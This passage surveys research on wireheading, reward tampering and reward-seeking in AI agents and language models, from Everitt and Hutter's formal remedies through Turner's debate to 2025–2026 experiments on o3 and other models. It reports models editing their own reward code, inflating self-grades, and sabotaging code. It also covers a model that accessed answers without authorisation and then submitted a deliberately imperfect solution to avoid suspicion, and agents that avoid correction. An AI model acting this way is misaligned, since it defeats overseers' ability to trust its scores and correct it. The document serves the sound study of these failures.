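The two should agree when the sensor is honest. If the agent has made the sensor show the maximum whatever happens, they usually come apart. With this constraint, an action is worth

$$\sum_s B(s \mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s),$$

and the observed reward drops out. The agent still learns from the rewards it gets, but it can't gain by arranging what they will teach it. Deciding to look in the fridge should not make anyone more confident that there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should.

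Their chess example shows the constraint at work. The agent can bring about a neutral position or a loss, and it considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| *u*₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor show 1, it becomes certain of *u*₂, because only *u*₂ gives a loss the value 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under either function, so an agent without the constraint will throw the game and fake the reward. The constraint forbids this because, in that state, *B* assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while *C* assigns it only 1/3. An honest loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the constrained agent prefers the neutral position.

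Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings. The sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of the reward, or always show the lowest reward (−3) or the highest (3). An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor showed 3. The constrained agent inferred *C* from two states known to have honest sensors. Under most parameter settings, it could then take only actions that led to honest sensors.

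The proof covers a single action and a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences to future work. It also needs a prior *C* that agrees with *B* wherever the sensor reading is accurate. If the designers supply a poor prior, the constraint could also rule out actions that don't tamper with the sensor. Another problem is that one of the candidate utility functions might value a high sensor reading for its own sake. That function fits every reward the agent could receive, so the prior has to make it very unlikely from the start. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne build on this difficulty in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, arguing that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward itself was the goal.

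Caution might also keep an agent from acting on the hypothesis that wireheading would bring it high reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* explains that an ordinary Bayesian agent that finds this hypothesis plausible would gain by trying wireheading to see whether it works. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges each action by the worst of its plausible hypotheses. One of these is that wireheading displeases the operators and brings little reward, so the agent never tries it.

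### Removing the incentive to tamper

Everitt and Hutter later joined Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna to study reward tampering, in which an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. The 2021 revision of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that the function receives. Its main tool is the causal influence diagram, a network with nodes for the agent's actions, its rewards and everything else relevant, and arrows from each node to those it can directly affect.

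An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if the diagram has a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path does not prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. For example, if a reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the diagram contains the path.

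The paper's running example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, and the reward at each step is

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

The weights initially reward rocks instead of diamonds by mistake. The user corrects them if the agent passes the user's tile. On two other tiles, the agent can switch each weight between −1 and 1 itself. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both weights to 1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

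The remedy is for the agent to judge all predicted futures by its current reward function, as Dewey's agent does with its utility function. Whether the agent then protects that function depends on how it plans. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues takes into account that a different reward function would change its later behaviour. It therefore protects its current function, including the mistake in it, by avoiding the user, and it gathers rocks. An agent could instead plan as if its current function would govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to change or protect the function, so it lets the user correct the weights and gathers diamonds, but it also won't guard its reward function against accidents.

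Both results assume that the reward function scores only the state of the world, and that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Miller and colleagues' paperclip machines break the second assumption, because others can see the machines' goals and respond to them. For the realistic agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

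Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna also consider an agent that tries to learn what reward function the user intended. In the grid, it goes straight to the user. Its designers must tell it how the user's corrections relate to the user's wishes, and if they get this wrong, it may ignore a genuine correction. It also has a reason to seek more information and could interrogate the user by force to get it. Alternatively, the agent can use the reward function that the user would have given it if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. It then has nothing to gain from manipulating the user's actual corrections.

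In a different grid, the agent can tamper with its inputs. It sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it appears to see in the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

In principle, a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history can prevent this. It could give reward only if the agent goes up one square, then right one square, and stops. But a designer who can write that down already has the solution and hardly needs a learning agent. Hibbard's more practical remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. This can work in the grid because the agent's view starts out accurate and the agent can clear the fakes later, so keeping track of the real diamonds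 will help it predict its future observations. The agent should evaluate the future with its present predictive model and plan as if it would keep using that model. Then it has no incentive to corrupt the model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has done its task.

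Designers can combine these remedies, and under the stated assumptions the resulting agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering. Like Yampolskiy, Everitt and his co-authors doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would stop a sufficiently capable agent, and they instead try to remove its motive to tamper. They leave open how to specify a good reward function and how to turn the principles into practical learning algorithms.

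### Tampering with beliefs

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) are less sure that beliefs are safe from tampering. They sort wireheading by what the agent corrupts: its reward signal, its reward function, its observations, the process that produces those observations, its beliefs, or the procedure that updates them. Which of these are worth corrupting depends on where the reward comes from. An agent gains nothing by faking observations that don't affect its reward. But a cleaning robot whose reward depends on its beliefs might find where in memory it stores its estimate of the dirt and change the estimate to zero.

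Whether the robot would make the edit depends on which beliefs it uses to judge the plan. Before the edit, it can predict that the floor will still be dirty afterwards. If it judges the plan by that prediction, it has no reason to make the edit. But if it goes by what it will believe after the edit, it is much like the hedonistic agent, except that it gives itself a false belief instead of an easy goal.

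Majha and colleagues demonstrated four of their six categories in the AIXIjs simulator, leaving out the two that involve beliefs. Each demonstration used a grid with a tile that corrupted one part of the agent's machinery. In the demonstration that came with the simulator, stepping on the tile replaced every later reward with the largest whole number the program could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The three new versions changed the reward function, the observations or the process that produces the observations. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead used it consistently. All the agents were reward maximisers, so the demonstrations confirm what Ring and Orseau had argued about reinforcement learners but do not test agents that value the state of the world.

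## Do trained AI systems seek reward?

Programmers wrote reward maximisation into those simulated agents, but developers make language models differently. They start with a neural network that has learned to predict text, let it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Nothing in the finished network has to refer to the score. Whether such a system will want reward depends on what the training produces, so the argument about delusion boxes doesn't settle the question.

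### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought that training would usually produce something else. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, was concerned with policy-gradient methods, a family of training algorithms. In their simplest form, these change the network's parameters θ after an action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

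where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward and α is a small step size. The gradient is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that action more likely. The reward only sets the size of the step, and the network need never receive it as an input. Turner proposes calling it a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something that the network enjoys.

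His example is a machine whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the machine's network was doing just then, such as recognising trash and picking it up. Suppose the machine later works out what the button does. Pressing it would strengthen the machine's tendency to press buttons, but its training has not taught it to seek reinforcement. If it cares about putting trash away, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, much like Omohundro's chess machine, though nobody gave the trash machine an explicit utility function.

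Training selects for networks that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, rewarding an agent for reaching the goal also trains it to reach red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly pursue other things. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but Turner thinks the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He grants that AIXI would wirehead, but he knows of no reason to think that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

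Turner acknowledges that a network that already acts to get reward will do so more often once training has rewarded it for that. He also says an agent that hits the reward button by accident early on will learn to hit it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. He expects intelligent agents to care somewhat about reward, as people do about pleasure, but not to make it their main goal.

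### Replies to Turner

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well things are going in the world, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. From its experience so far, the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned to control what the camera sees and has a reason to stop people from taking the paper away.

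This argument assumes that the agent generates hypotheses at least as well as a person, plans rationally under uncertainty and has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended. The agent must also be able to run the experiment with little loss of reward, interfere with its reward and overcome anyone who objects. Turner could accept all of these assumptions. He doubts that training produces an agent that plans to get reward, whereas the argument starts from such an agent and concerns what it will take its reward to be.

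Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, addressed that doubt in a reply under the essay. He argued that once a network understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour that choice. He thought limited exploration would protect the motive to complete the task only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Real graders make mistakes. If a grader is wrong about one task in fifty, a network that predicts those mistakes gains a small advantage, which training can reinforce thousands of times.

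Steven Byrnes took a position between them. He argued that reward and task completion may coincide early in training, and that the network could come to want either or both. He preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Other critics objected that Turner's argument covers too few kinds of learning. It fits a system like AlphaZero poorly, because that program searches ahead for moves it predicts will win. In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to methods that learn a policy without a model for planning ahead.

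Turner's argument has another weakness when applied to language models. A language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins, whereas Turner had argued that a network would learn to care about trash long before it had any idea of reward. A language model can therefore reason about reward from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since withdrawn this part of his argument and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that chooses reward over completing the task, and interferes with the reward signal to get it, in more than 70% of varied cases.

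### Why cheating does not settle the question

Reward hacking and reward tampering are behaviors, while reward-seeking is a motive. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, illustrates the difference with a well-known program that learned to spin a boat in circles in a racing game because this scored well. The program was hacking its reward but could not have been seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might consider faking the answers to a programming test and decide against it only because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward, even though it behaves as its developers intended.

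Counting exploits therefore can't show whether Turner or Christiano is right. A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive either. A model that mentions getting a high reward might only be trying to do well, or it might be repeating what it has read about AI.

### Training models to corrupt their own scores

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether mild forms of gaming would lead a language model to tamper with its reward. They trained it on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse behaviour, beginning with agreeing with users' political views and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward, which it had not had in training. The model edited its reward in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never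 did so in 100,000 trials.

This is reward tampering, and training made it more common. Turner emphasises how rarely the model did it, even though it could easily have changed the code. But the model had never practised this form of tampering, so some of what it learned from the milder tasks must have carried over. The experiment does not show whether the model was seeking a higher reward or had learned a broader habit of cheating.

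*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, much easier access to their reward. Africa and Ting trained them to do arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles, under three conditions. In the control condition, an external measure of the answer's quality determined the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, this grade was the reward.

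When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries (the selfgrade condition), its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and by 0.55 in the honest condition, where high grades earned nothing. More than half of the inflation thus appeared without a reward for high grades, and control over the reward accounts for roughly the remaining 0.37. For film reviews, the inflation was only about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition and almost zero in the honest one. Mistral overrated itself on arithmetic but still got about three quarters of it right.

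The models obtained what Omohundro calls counterfeit utility, but the designers had given them control of the score. This could have happened without the models seeking reward, because training reinforces whatever a model did before a high reward, and here that included giving itself a high grade. Turner's account predicts the same result. Both models were small and about the same size, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether greater capability makes the problem worse.

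Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, also let a small model set the reward for its own answers, but did not directly reward it for choosing high numbers. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The model's ratings influence what it will become, which gives it some of the power that Yampolskiy imagined. The runs began from the same model and ended very differently. Some versions claimed human-like feelings, one wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another learned to say that its own answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and such a small model may not have understood how its ratings would change it.

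### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that learning to reward hack could lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through specially written documents or through its instructions, and then trained it on programming tasks that the company used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, including of the research project's own code.

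Most of this is reward hacking, though some of the exploits interfered with the software that ran the tests, which is close to tampering. The wider misconduct appeared as the model learned to cheat, which suggests that training caused it. But sabotage earned the model no reward, so a desire for reward does not obviously explain it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked for Anthropic: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable. A model that cheats with permission has less reason to conclude that it is the sort of system that breaks rules.

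The effect depends on how developers train the model. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models of several sizes. The models consistently hacked rewards but showed only some of the wider misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* reports an experiment in which models cheated without the more serious misconduct. In all these cases the training algorithm, not the model itself, changed the model's goals, and the results can be explained without assuming that the models foresaw or wanted the change.

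### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

To test for reward-seeking itself, researchers need to know what a model would do if it believed that something else earned reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed such beliefs by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what graders reward. They chose this over stating the graders' preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise that it was being tested.

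Beliefs about the grader alone would not be enough. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain programming style might adopt the style because it assumes that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model. In one, the documents said that the grader *G* preferred a feature *f*, while another authority *D*, such as users or the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other copy, they reversed the preferences. If *R* is the rate at which a copy shows the feature, their measure is based on the gap

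$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. The tests used three harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of tasks. The gaps between users, company leadership and an invented EU law changed much less, so a general change in how the model treats authority is unlikely to explain the result. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but on two of the four main sets of tasks it was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

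They also set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Believes grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
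| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. With that belief, the model usually left the task unfinished, even though it had learned that the company's leadership wanted the task done. Turner defines a reward optimizer as a model that gives up the task for reward. But this model had also made a promise, so its choice was not purely between reward and the task.

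The method worked fairly well on models with known aims. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leadership, and the method usually identified the right aim. It did worst with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that version. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

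These experiments are better evidence of reward-seeking than a record of cheating would be, and in the o3 results, reward-seeking increases with training. The results do not separate the effect of training from that of capability, since later versions of a model are usually more capable. The researchers checked whether later versions were better at absorbing the documents, or more likely to recall them because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the trend.

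The trend may not appear in every model. A replication by vigji (2026), *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against the idea that such training always makes a model seek reward, though one negative result from a different model doesn't overturn the findings on o3.

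Newer models also show signs of attention to graders. According to Højmark and colleagues' review of developers' safety reports, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 work, treats these findings as evidence of awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking.

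Other cases in the review show reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in that test setup. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A model aiming only for a high score would have no reason to hold back unless it expected someone to check. This suggests that the Mythos model was reasoning about its evaluators, but it doesn't show why the model took their judgement into account.

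### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Turner noted in 2022 that training on a broad set of tasks might favour thoughts about reward. If developers run 10,000 training episodes on a single task, a habit that suits only that task and a habit of working out what the grader rewards could each be useful in all 10,000. If they spread the episodes evenly over 100 tasks, a habit that suits only one task is useful in only 100 episodes, while the habit of studying the grader may still help in every one. But Turner argued that varied training also selects for agents that simply do each rewarded task, so variety does not guarantee reward-seeking.

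*Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can begin as a very rare way of reasoning and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, in a relation close to a power law. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI companies and safety groups, gives a more general way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common.

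If the simple mathematical model describes real training well, reward-seeking could become more common as developers train models on more kinds of work, even if they fix each exploit they find. But this prediction depends on the training process, and it does not imply that every sufficiently capable agent will seek reward, which is closer to what the strong version of Yampolskiy's claim requires.

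### Reward as an end or a means

A model might also seek reward without caring about it for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues designed their measure to cover both a model that values a grader's approval as an end and one that wants approval so that its developers won't modify it. The difference matters for Yampolskiy's argument because a model that gets high scores to avoid modification is protecting a goal it already has, as the principle of goal-content integrity predicts. It might stop trying to please the grader once the grader could no longer affect it.

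The two are difficult to tell apart. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning about what its evaluators wanted it to think was so layered that almost any interpretation fit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a system might want something close to reward, such as whatever helps its behaviour survive training, and that these motives carry different risks.

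An agent that takes control of its reward signal isn't necessarily wireheading. Quintin Pope says in a note to Turner's 2022 essay that the trash-collecting machine would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from using it to change the machine's values. It could then leave the button unpressed and keep collecting trash.
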